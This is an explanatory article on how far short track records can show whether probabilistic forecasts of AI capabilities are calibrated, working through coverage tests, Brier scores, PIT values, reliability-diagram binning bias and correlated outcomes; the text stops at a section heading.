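# How far short track records can show whether probabilistic forecasts of AI capabilities are reliable

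## What does it mean to check a probabilistic forecast of AI capabilities?

A forecast of AI capabilities predicts what AI systems will be able to do and when, such as the best score on a test by some future date, the length of a software job that a model will be able to finish unaided by then, or the year in which machines will outperform professionals at most work. Many forecasters now attach probabilities to these predictions, or give a range and the chance that the result will fall inside it. Such forecasts are harder to check than flat predictions because a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance has allowed for both outcomes. Weather forecasters deal with this by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened across many forecasts, but AI forecasters have few results to use for this comparison.

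The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a typical forecast of this kind. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) into one number per model. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch's researchers fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 models that had set a record since September 2024. That was the month OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The researchers then calculated a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next record-holder. If that model is released on 1 January 2027, the interval is 166.2 to 176.4, and the trend value is just under 170.

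A score of 171 on that day would fall inside the interval, but it would prove very little. Suppose the method is either sound, so that 90% of results fall inside its intervals, or overconfident, so that only 60% do. Someone who began at even odds would be 60% confident that the method is sound after seeing one result inside the interval. A result outside it would instead lower their confidence to 20%, which is a larger change, but a sound method also misses one time in ten.

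A single result can discredit the forecast if the forecaster gave it almost no chance. A score of 200, for example, would be 30 points above the trend line, while the upper end of the forecast interval is only about six points above it. Results near the edge of the interval are harder to judge because the index score is itself an estimate. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, more than half as wide as the forecast interval for January. With that much measurement error, a score of 166 or 177 would hardly settle whether the forecast had hit or missed.

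### Calibration, coverage, sharpness and the Brier score

Calibration, or reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines it separately for each forecast value, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gave 70% should happen, and likewise at 20% or 95%. The equivalent for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them, so calibrated 90% intervals have 90% coverage.

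A forecaster could reach 90% coverage without knowing anything by giving the range "0 to 1,000" nine times and an extremely narrow range the tenth time. Coverage does not measure sharpness, which is how narrow or decisive a forecast is, whether or not it is calibrated. If two forecasters' 90% intervals both have 90% coverage, the forecaster whose intervals span 10 index points is more useful than the one whose intervals span 20.

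The Brier score combines these qualities into one number for yes/no questions. It is the mean of (x − y)², where x is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Statisticians call this scoring rule proper because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance and states x expects a score of 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x². This is smallest at x = 0.7, where it equals 0.21, and rises to 0.30 if the forecaster says the event is certain to happen.

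Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, each about whether the best score on some benchmark will pass a threshold by the end of the year. The score passes the threshold on four of the first five questions and one of the last five.

| Forecaster | Questions 1–5 | Questions 6–10 | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the base rate | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
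| Tells the groups apart | 80% | 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Claims certainty | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The last two columns come from a decomposition that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, in which the mean score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, and here it is 0.25 for everyone.

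A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, for example by giving every event a 50% chance when half of them happen. But these forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know which benchmarks AI systems will beat. So a claim that a forecaster "is calibrated" means little until someone has compared the forecasts with the base rate. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecaster, because nobody knows the base rate until the results are in, and last year's rate may be a poor guide to this year's in a field where scores keep rising.

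The forecaster who claimed certainty was wrong twice and still beat the base rate on the Brier score. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is harsher: it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who declares an outcome impossible and then sees it occur. This has happened to real forecasters. In a comparison of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares from 2016 and 2017, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, and an infinite logarithmic score. (Ten answers are also far too few to show that a match between 80% and four out of five is more than luck; the next section does that calculation.)

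### Where the forecasts come from, and how a record builds up

Forecasts of AI capabilities have three main sources. The first is human judgement, which researchers gather through expert surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets. The second is the trend over time, which forecasters such as Epoch AI extend after plotting past scores against release dates. The third is a scaling relation, which links performance to the resources behind a model. For example, a developer might train several small models, plot their scores against the computing power each one used, and extend the line to predict the score of a much larger one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research institute RAND, divides the field in much the same way, although its "compute-centric models" also project how much computing power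 the world will have.

These sources go wrong for different reasons. A trend over time fails when the pace of progress changes. A scaling relation predicts a score from the amount of computing power used, so it can still hold when the pace changes, but it needs a separate guess about when anyone will use that much. Human forecasters can take both trends and scaling relations into account, but they can also copy one another, so a crowd of them may provide less information than its size suggests.

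A forecasting method can build a track record in two ways. A live record consists of forecasts that people published before the results existed. For example, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress during 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their predictions with what happened. A backtest fits a method to data up to some past date and scores it on what came later.

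The capabilities index allows a small backtest. Nine reasoning models had set records by the end of December 2025. A straight line through their scores reaches 160.7 on 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 was released, and that model scored 162.5. The error is under two points six months ahead, but anyone who runs this test in late 2026 already knows that a straight line fits the period and that it should start in September 2024. Forecasters in the autumn of 2024 knew neither. For mid-December of that year, Epoch AI's separate line for non-reasoning models has a 90% interval of 129.0 to 139.2, and OpenAI's o1, released two days later, scored 142.7, above that range. Whether the method passes therefore depends on which line the tester chooses, and the tester already knows the results when choosing.

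Live forecasts largely remove this problem, provided that they are made before the results come out, but the dates need checking. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Respondents forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach at 80% success by the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 3 hours among members of the public, against a starting value of 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR, which runs the measurement, added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Anyone who answered in the last three days of the survey could have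 seen that result first.

The main drawback of a live record is that collecting ten years of annual forecasts takes ten years, whereas a backtest on ten years of data takes an afternoon.

### Why evaluation rounds are few

An evaluation round is a set of test results that become known at about the same time and share models, methods and surprises. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. A forecaster who had predicted an index score for each model would have received four outcomes from one round, three of them reflecting OpenAI's latest methods.

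New records come often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader on the capabilities index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that GPT-4 led for roughly a year and o1, with the next-longest run, for a little over three months.

Record-setting releases are neither evenly spaced nor independent, so a new leader every seven weeks does not provide seven independent tests a year. In Epoch AI's list of 13 record-setting reasoning models, a 104-day gap was followed by a 16-day gap in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI built ten of the 13. Epoch AI listed about twenty more models between Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and the start of September, but none set a record. Forecasts that look a year ahead provide only one test a year unless their periods overlap,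 and then the same surprise affects several of them.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the ceiling, and to each other, that their scores no longer distinguish them. As a rough generalization, Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. (Language models drafted most of the text of their review, and researchers checked and revised it.) In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. The share was already 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old, and it was 54.5% among those more than five years old.

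Those percentages depend heavily on how the saturation index treats the number of test items. The index takes the gap between the best and the fifth-best model, divides it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and computes exp(−R²), so a value near 1 means that the leaders are indistinguishable. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items when calculating the standard error. For a benchmark of 1,000 items on which the leader scores 90% and the fifth model 86%, this gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation, whereas using the full 1,000 would give less than 0.001. When the researchers tested this choice, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The index can also be high when all the leading models do equally badly, in which case the benchmark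 may start to separate models again later. The 42.9% is therefore better evidence that young benchmarks can stop distinguishing the leading models than of how long a benchmark lasts.

If a benchmark stays informative for two years and the forecasts look one year ahead, it gives a forecaster about two rounds of useful tests. Later results test very little, since anyone can predict that a score of 97% will end the next year between 97% and 100%. The forecaster then has to move to a new benchmark. A later section discusses whether the old record still counts after such a move, or after a revision of the same benchmark.

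Long-range forecasts do not yet add any rounds to a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the median estimates of 80% and 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The forecast would fit comfortably with such a system arriving in 2038 or with none arriving by the end of 2039.

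Forecasts of one-off events such as general AI therefore have no resolved record for judging their calibration. Some early deadlines have passed, though. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general AI by the end of 2025. He defined general AI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction as false. A missed deadline counts against the person who set it, but it does little to show whether a forecast of 2035 is better than one of 2060. When general AI does arrive, it will provide only one outcome for checking thousands of forecasts.

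A record of resolved forecasts covers some number of rounds, T, with some number of outcomes in each round, N. A survey that has asked 20 questions a year for three years has T = 3 and N = 20, while one that has asked three questions a year for 20 years has T = 20 and N = 3. Both can report 60 resolved forecasts. But in the three-year survey, a single new training method could push all 20 results in one year above the forecasts, so there are only three chances to see how the forecaster copes with such a surprise.

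## How much can a handful of independent outcomes show?

Suppose the outcomes in a record are independent, so that 60 resolved forecasts provide 60 separate pieces of evidence. This is the most favourable case, and the next section works out how much shared surprises weaken the evidence. Even 60 independent outcomes would leave considerable uncertainty about whether the forecasts are reliable, and most records of AI forecasts contain far fewer.

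### Counting hits and misses

If a forecaster's 90% intervals really have 90% coverage, the probability that five independent results all fall inside them is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With 70% coverage it would be 0.17, and with 50% it would be 0.03. Five hits out of five therefore make 50% coverage hard to believe, but 70% remains quite possible.

The same arithmetic gives a lower bound. The lowest coverage at which five straight hits would still have a 5% chance is the solution of c⁵ = 0.05, which is 0.55, so the forecaster can claim with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 55%. One miss in the five would reduce that to 34%. (Clopper and Pearson published this type of bound in 1934, and Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, build confidence bands for whole calibration curves out of it.)

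If all n outcomes fall inside a forecaster's intervals, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on coverage is 0.05 to the power 1/n. This bound passes 80% after 14 straight hits and 90% after 29. But a forecaster with exactly 90% coverage has less than a 5% chance of 29 straight hits, so a forecaster who gets them probably has intervals that are too wide. It makes more sense to ask how many outcomes are needed to distinguish 90% coverage from something clearly worse, such as 80%.

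Suppose the tester wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a forecaster whose coverage is 90%, and an 80% chance of catching one whose coverage is 80%. With the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, the number of outcomes needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1]² ≈ 69.

An exact calculation gives a somewhat larger number. If the tester instead assumes 80% coverage and wants evidence that it is 90%, the formula gives 83 outcomes. A forecaster who gets one independent outcome per quarter would need 17 years to collect 69 outcomes.

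Gross overconfidence takes fewer outcomes to detect than mild overconfidence. A forecaster whose intervals have 90% coverage has only a 0.9% chance of missing three or more outcomes out of five, so three misses are good grounds for rejecting a claim of 90% coverage. This rule would have a 50% chance of catching a forecaster whose true coverage is 50%, but only a 16% chance if the true coverage is 70%.

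How impressive five hits are also depends on the alternative. Someone who starts at even odds between 90% and 60% coverage will be 88% confident in the higher figure after five hits. If the alternative is 80% coverage, the same five hits raise their confidence only to 64%. (All these figures assume that the tester fixed the number of outcomes in advance; a tester who checks after every result and stops when the record looks good needs the sequential tests described in a later section.)

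Yes/no forecasts are no easier to check. In the previous section's table, one forecaster gave five events an 80% chance and four of them happened. The observed frequency matches the forecast exactly, but the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from 28% to 99%. The probability of four out of five is 0.41 if the true frequency is 80% and 0.26 if it is 60%, so the result favours 80% over 60% by a factor of only 1.6.

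### Using the whole forecast distribution

Scoring forecasts only as hits or misses discards information, because a result in the middle of an interval counts the same as one just inside the edge. If forecasters state a full distribution, the tester can also measure how far each result falls from the centre. Suppose a forecaster predicts an index score using a normal distribution with a mean of 170 and a standard deviation of 3, and the actual score is 173. The standardised error is the actual score minus the predicted mean, divided by the stated standard deviation, which is 1 here.

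If the errors are normal with mean zero, the standardised errors can be used to estimate the ratio of the true spread to the stated one. Suppose four standardised errors have a root mean square of 1, the ideal result for a calibrated forecaster. Their squares sum to 4, and dividing that sum by the square of the ratio gives a quantity with a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a 95% probability of lying between 0.484 and 11.14. The 95% interval for the ratio therefore runs from √(4/11.14) to √(4/0.484), or from about 0.60 to 2.87. The forecaster's 90% intervals would cover more than 99% of results at the lower end of that range and 43% at the upper end.

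With 20 outcomes and the same root mean square, the interval for the ratio narrows to between 0.77 and 1.44, and with 50 to between 0.84 and 1.24. The tester who needed 69 hits and misses to tell 90% coverage from 80% would need about 48 standardised errors. That saving depends on the errors being normally distributed. If large surprises are more common than a normal distribution allows, four small errors are weak evidence that the fifth will be small, and one large error can dominate the estimate.

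The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the actual result. In the example, a score of 173 has a PIT of 0.84. The PIT does not require a normal distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values are uniform, so a tenth of them fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. A result lies inside the central 90% interval when its PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95, so uniform PIT values imply correct coverage at every level.

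A single extreme PIT value can discredit a forecast. A calibrated forecaster would see a value at least as extreme as 0.998, in either direction, about once in 250 forecasts. But *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) notes that testers can assess calibration only for a collection of forecasts.

The usual way to check a collection of forecasts is to draw a histogram of the PIT values. A U shape means that too many results landed in the tails, so the forecasts were too narrow. A hump means that they were too wide, and a slope means that they were biased in one direction. Five values are too few to show a meaningful shape, so a tester might instead use a general test of uniformity such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions. For five values, that gap must exceed 0.563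 to be significant at the 5% level.

Suppose all five results land very close to the forecaster's medians, with PIT values between 0.44 and 0.56. The stated spreads were far too wide, but the largest gap is at most 0.56, which is too small for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to reject calibration. If the forecasts were normal, a chi-squared test of the spread does reject it, with a p-value below 0.005. With so few results, a test for one specific fault can detect a problem that a general test misses.

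PIT values can also be uniform when the forecasts are wrong. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) gives an example in which three situations occur equally often and the forecaster divides the possible results into three ranges.

| Situation | Stated chance of low / middle / high | True chance of low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% / 25% / 25% | 50% / 10% / 40% |
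| B | 25% / 50% / 25% | 10% / 80% / 10% |
| C | 25% / 25% / 50% | 40% / 10% / 50% |

The errors cancel, so the PIT values are exactly uniform across the three situations combined. But in situation A, the forecast gives a high result a 25% chance, and one occurs 40% of the time. *On reliability analysis of multi-categorical forecasts* (Bröcker, 2008) makes the same point about a similar histogram that weather forecasters use for sets of simulated outcomes. A flat histogram is necessary for reliability but not sufficient. Similarly, an AI forecaster's 90% intervals could be too narrow for new benchmarks and too wide for old ones, yet still contain 90% of outcomes overall. To detect this, the tester has to split the record by type of benchmark, which leaves fewer outcomes in each part.

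### How a reliability diagram is built, and how its bins mislead

The standard plot for yes/no forecasts is the reliability diagram, which shows observed frequencies against stated probabilities. Few stated probabilities repeat exactly, so the tester first sorts them into bins. NOAA's *Probability Verification* uses the common layout of ten bins with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For each bin, the tester plots the share of events that happened against the bin's midpoint or average forecast. A point on the diagonal means that the observed share matches the forecast probability.

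The shape of a reliability diagram can depend heavily on the number of bins. In the paper that introduced the CORP method described below, Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 86 forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven bins and got very different diagrams. With ten bins, a sharp spike appeared near a forecast probability of 25%, where there were few forecasts.

Wide bins are less noisy, but they can hide errors. Suppose a forecaster gives some events a 60% chance and an equal number a 90% chance, and 75% of each group happen. In a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 75%, so the bin's point lies on the diagonal even though every forecast was 15 percentage points off.

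Narrow bins create a different problem, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If the forecaster makes 20 forecasts, two at the centre of each of the ten standard bins, the observed frequency in each bin can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so no point can land on the diagonal. In the bin centred on 45%, the frequency is 0% or 100% about half the time.

Those gaps inflate the miscalibration part of the Brier score. In the usual binned form, this is the average squared gap between observed frequency and stated probability, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If a bin holds m forecasts of probability z, and z is the true probability, the observed frequency has mean z, so the expected squared gap is its variance, z(1 − z)/m. The expected Brier score for a single forecast is z(1 − z). So for a calibrated forecaster with m forecasts in every bin, the expected miscalibration part is 1/m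 of the expected Brier score.

Across the ten bin centres, z(1 − z) averages 0.1675, which is the expected Brier score. With two forecasts per bin, the expected miscalibration term is half of this, or about 0.084, though the true miscalibration is zero. For comparison, a forecaster who is really ten points off in every bin adds only 0.01 to the term. The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of forecasts:

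| Forecasts | Per bin | Expected miscalibration term | Root-mean-square gap from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.084 | 29 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.017 | 13 points |
| 200 | 20 | 0.008 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.002 | 4 points |

A record needs 168 forecasts before the noise falls below what a real ten-point error in every bin would contribute. A fixed pass mark such as "a term below 0.02 counts as calibrated" therefore makes no sense across records of different lengths. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) found the same problem in simulations with a related measure.

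Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence levels resembled those of an image-recognition network. With samples of 200 and 15 bins of equal width, the standard measure systematically gave large calibration errors. They found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that it was smaller when each bin held the same number of forecasts than when the bins had equal width.

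The bias also makes comparisons unreliable. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the overestimate can differ from one model to another. A calibrated forecaster who says 50% all 20 times puts every forecast in one bin and has an expected miscalibration term of 0.013. The equally calibrated forecaster who uses all ten bins has an expected term of 0.084, and so looks over six times worse despite being more informative.

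A miscalibrated forecaster can even have a lower expected miscalibration term than a calibrated one. Suppose a forecaster states 25% for events whose true chance is 15%, and 75% for events whose true chance is 85%, with two forecasts of each kind. The expected term is 0.074. It would be higher, at 0.094, if the stated probabilities were exactly right, because outcomes vary more when the chance is 25% or 75% than when it is 15% or 85%. *T-Cal* (2022) constructs a similar case, in which the uncorrected measure is lower on average for an underconfident predictor than for a calibrated one, and a test based on that measure fails.

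### What consistency bands, CORP and bias correction can repair

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed drawing bars that show how far the points would stray from the diagonal by chance if the forecasts were reliable. In a simple version, the tester assumes that every stated probability is correct and has a computer use it to draw a random yes or no for each forecast. The computer calculates the frequency of yes in each bin, repeats this thousands of times, and marks the range that contains the middle 90% of results for each bin. These ranges form a consistency band around the diagonal, and a point outside the band is evidence of miscalibration.

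The band helps readers avoid mistaking noise for error, but it doesn't make up for having too few forecasts. For the 20 forecasts in the example, the 90% band runs from 0% to 100% in six of the ten bins, so no result in those bins could count against the forecaster. Even in the 5% bin, the point would leave the band only if both events happened.

Longer records bring a multiple-comparisons problem. If each of ten bins has a separate 90% band, a calibrated forecaster has a 65% chance of at least one point falling outside its band. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which sets out a testing protocol for forecasts used by small farmers, warns that apparent skill can arise by chance when people report it for many locations or thresholds. It also suggests checking the baseline forecast in the same way as the forecast being tested. If a baseline built from historical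 frequencies looks miscalibrated, the sample may be too small.

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan designed their CORP diagram to remove the arbitrary choice of bins. It assumes only that events given higher probabilities happen at least as often as events given lower ones, and it uses isotonic regression to find the best-fitting frequencies under that assumption. Suppose a forecaster gives five events chances of 20%, 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the second, fourth and fifth happen. The algorithm starts with each forecast in its own bin, so the observed frequencies are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The frequency drops from the second forecast to the third, which violates the assumption, so the algorithm merges those two bins and gives both forecasts a frequency of 0.5. The frequencies are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the algorithm stops because they no longer drop anywhere.

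The miscalibration term is the Brier score of the original forecasts minus the Brier score of these fitted frequencies. In the example, this is 0.172 − 0.100 = 0.072. The method always produces the same diagram from the same data. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, it also estimated the true frequencies more accurately than ordinary binning at every sample size they tried.

But the five-forecast diagram also implies that events given a 20% chance never happen and that those given a 70% chance always do. The CORP term can never be negative, so chance can only push it up from zero. It equals the ordinary binned term, including its bias, when the forecasts take a few fixed values and the observed frequencies already rise from one value to the next. Forecasters can help a little by using a small set of round probabilities. The estimation error then shrinks with the square root of the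 sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. If the probabilities can take any value, the error shrinks with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as much.

*A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) corrects this bias by estimating the noise in each bin from how mixed its outcomes are, then subtracting it. If o of the m events in a bin happened, the amount to subtract is o(m − o)/[m(m − 1)], divided by the total number of forecasts. In the example with 20 forecasts, each bin where one of the two events happened lowers the miscalibration term by 0.025, while a bin where both or neither happened leaves it unchanged. On average, these subtractions add up to 0.084 and exactly cancel the bias.

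These corrections do not cancel the noise in any single record. For the same calibrated forecaster, the corrected term has a standard deviation of 0.058, nearly six times the 0.01 that a real ten-point error would add. The corrected term is often negative, although the true value cannot be. The correction also needs at least two forecasts in a bin, because noise cannot be estimated from a single outcome. A related adjustment to the Brier score in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) requires two forecasts in each group, and three to estimate its uncertainty.

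Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on 100 simulated records of 250 forecasts each, with a true miscalibration term of 0.034. The correction changed the average bias in the estimated term from 0.0032 to −0.0012. But the estimates varied between records with a standard deviation of about 0.012, so their average squared error fell by only about 5%. Siegert also scored more than 3,000 daily temperature forecasts for Dresden, covering ten years. The estimated miscalibration term was 0.0009, and two standard deviations of its uncertainty were about as large.

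All three remedies assume that outcomes are independent or nearly independent, and Dimitriadis and colleagues state this caveat for their own bands. Even with these remedies, failing to find miscalibration doesn't prove that the forecasts are calibrated.

### Which questions need the least data

The simplest question a short record can help answer is whether the forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low on average, because the tester can use every outcome to estimate one number. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) tests a classifier that gives the probability that a moving object is a near-Earth asteroid or comet. It first compares the number of such objects found with the sum of the stated probabilities. It then estimates one factor by which to multiply all the stated odds. A factor of 2, for example, would turn a stated 50% into 67%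 and a stated 10% into 18%. The paper draws a full reliability diagram only as a complement to these steps.

In the example with 20 forecasts, the stated probabilities add up to 10, so a calibrated forecaster should see about 10 events, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Anything from 7 to 13 would be unremarkable. The record could therefore reveal an average bias of about 18 percentage points. This test is crude, but it is better than using ten separate points that typically stray by 29 percentage points.

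For forecasts of scores, the equivalent measure is the average standardised error. With four outcomes, its 95% margin of error is 0.98, or about one stated standard deviation. If the stated spread is correct, a one-sided 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a bias of one stated standard deviation after seven outcomes, and a bias of half that size after 25. Someone forecasting AI capabilities can realistically collect seven outcomes, and the larger bias would be important to detect because it would mean, for instance, that progress was consistently faster than forecast.

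It is harder to tell whether the forecaster is overconfident. For yes/no forecasts, Lai and colleagues describe a method that David Cox published in 1958. It fits the true log-odds as a straight-line function of the stated log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Calibrated forecasts have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means overconfidence. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, events given a 90% chance happen 75% of the time.

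For the 20 evenly spread forecasts in the example, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% margin on the slope of about 0.93 either way. An estimate of exactly 1 would therefore be compatible with both severe overconfidence and severe underconfidence. If the forecaster had said only 40% and 60%, the margin would be 2.2, because forecasts near 50% provide little information about the slope. That forecaster's average bias could still be measured to within about 21 percentage points.

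For forecasts of scores, the estimated spread of the errors also depends on what the tester assumes about bias. The interval of 0.60 to 2.87 applies when the errors are assumed to have a mean of zero. If the tester has to estimate the mean from the same four results, and the errors have a sample standard deviation of 1, the interval is wider, from 0.57 to 3.73.

Estimating a full calibration curve, which means checking every probability separately, takes far more data. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues say their confidence bands, which assume little more than that the curve never falls, need at least 5,000 observations to be reasonably narrow. In simulations with predicted averages instead of probabilities, *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) found that even with 50,000 observations, a standard test detected the mildest of three kinds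 of miscalibration only about 60% of the time.

A survey that asks 20 questions a year would take 250 years to reach 5,000 answers. A short record therefore cannot show that an AI forecaster is calibrated "at every probability level", but a few years of outcomes may be enough to test for a large average bias if those outcomes are close to independent.

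## Why do correlated outcomes add less evidence than their number suggests?

Forecasts that resolve in the same evaluation round tend to be wrong together, because one surprise, or common shock, can affect them all. The sample sizes in the previous section are for independent outcomes, so they are too small whenever common shocks are possible.

### The variance of a pooled hit rate

Suppose a tester has T rounds with N interval forecasts in each. Let X be 1 if a result falls inside its interval and 0 otherwise. The pooled hit rate is the average of X over all NT results. Each X has variance σ², which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for intervals with 90% coverage. Any two Xs from the same round have correlation ρ, and results from different rounds are independent.

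The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. A round has N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², since each pair counts twice. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the round's average:

σ²/N + σ²ρ(N − 1)/N = σ²(1 − ρ)/N + σ²ρ.

Averaging over T independent rounds divides this by T, so the variance of the pooled hit rate is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding tasks to each round shrinks σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) towards zero. It does nothing to σ²ρ/T, which falls only when the tester adds rounds.

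The effective sample size is the number of independent outcomes that would give the same precision. Setting σ²/n equal to the variance above gives n = NT/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which approaches T/ρ as N grows. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, gives the same expression as a simple case of the "Moulton factor", the ratio of the true variance to the variance an analyst would calculate by assuming independence.

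A record of four rounds of 50 tasks with ρ = 0.3 has a design effect of 15.7, so its 200 results are equivalent to 12.7 independent outcomes. The standard error of a 90% coverage estimate is 0.084, compared with 0.021 if the results were independent. Even with unlimited tasks in each round, the record would be equivalent to only 13.3 independent outcomes. The table shows the effective sample size of a four-round record for other values of ρ.

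| ρ | 10 tasks per round | 50 tasks per round | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 200 | no limit |
| 0.05 | 27.6 | 58.0 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 21.1 | 33.9 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 7.8 | 8 |

Two surveys from the first section each had 60 resolved forecasts. With ρ = 0.3, the survey with 20 questions a year for three years gives as much evidence as about 9 independent outcomes, and the one with three questions a year for 20 years gives as much as 37.5. Distinguishing 90% coverage from 80% took about 69 independent outcomes. With 50 tasks per round and the same ρ, reaching that number takes about 22 rounds, and unlimited tasks per round would only reduce the total to about 21.

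MacKinnon and colleagues point out that small correlations also matter if the rounds are large. With 1,000 tasks per round and ρ = 0.01, the design effect is 11. A tester who assumes independence would report a standard error less than a third of the true one.

A simple model shows why adding tasks to each round provides limited evidence. Suppose that 95.5% of results fall inside the forecaster's intervals in nine rounds out of ten, but only 41% do in the tenth, when a new method causes a surprise. Overall coverage is 90%, and ρ is 0.3. A record of four rounds has a 66% chance of containing no surprise, and its pooled hit rate will then be close to 95.5% however many tasks there are. If the record contains one surprise, the hit rate will be about 82%. More tasks per round would bring the hit rate closer to 95.5% or 82%, not to the forecaster's long-run coverage of 90%.

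### Which correlation matters

How much evidence correlated outcomes add depends on the correlation between the forecaster's errors, which can differ greatly from the correlation between the scores. Scores on two benchmarks may rise together for years because models are improving. If the forecaster predicted the rise, the remaining errors may be only weakly correlated. The measured correlations between AI benchmarks in a later section may therefore differ from the correlations between forecast errors.

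The value of ρ also depends on what the tester is estimating. Suppose the standardised errors on any two tasks in a round are normal and have a correlation of 0.3. A tester who wants the average error, to check for bias, should use ρ = 0.3. But hits and misses on the corresponding 90% intervals have a correlation of only about 0.06, because a moderate shock shifts every result without pushing many of them out of their intervals. Four rounds of 50 tasks would be worth 12.7 independent outcomes for measuring bias and about 52 for measuring coverage. For the hits to have a correlation of 0.3, the errors would need one of nearly 0.7. (This holds for normal errors. Rare, very large shocks can make misses cluster even when the errors have a low correlation in ordinary years.)

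A forecaster can make correlated errors without doing anything wrong. If 50 questions resolved one at a time, a calibrated forecaster who saw each result before making the next forecast would have uncorrelated errors, because each forecast would already account for anything predictable about its error. Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid used this property in 1993 to test forecasts that depend on earlier results, and Lai and colleagues later used it to build confidence intervals for the accuracy of such forecasts. Within an evaluation round, though, the forecaster answers all 50 questions before seeing any results, so someone who underestimates the pace of progress can't use the first result to correct the second answer.

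### What 51 states add to one presidential election

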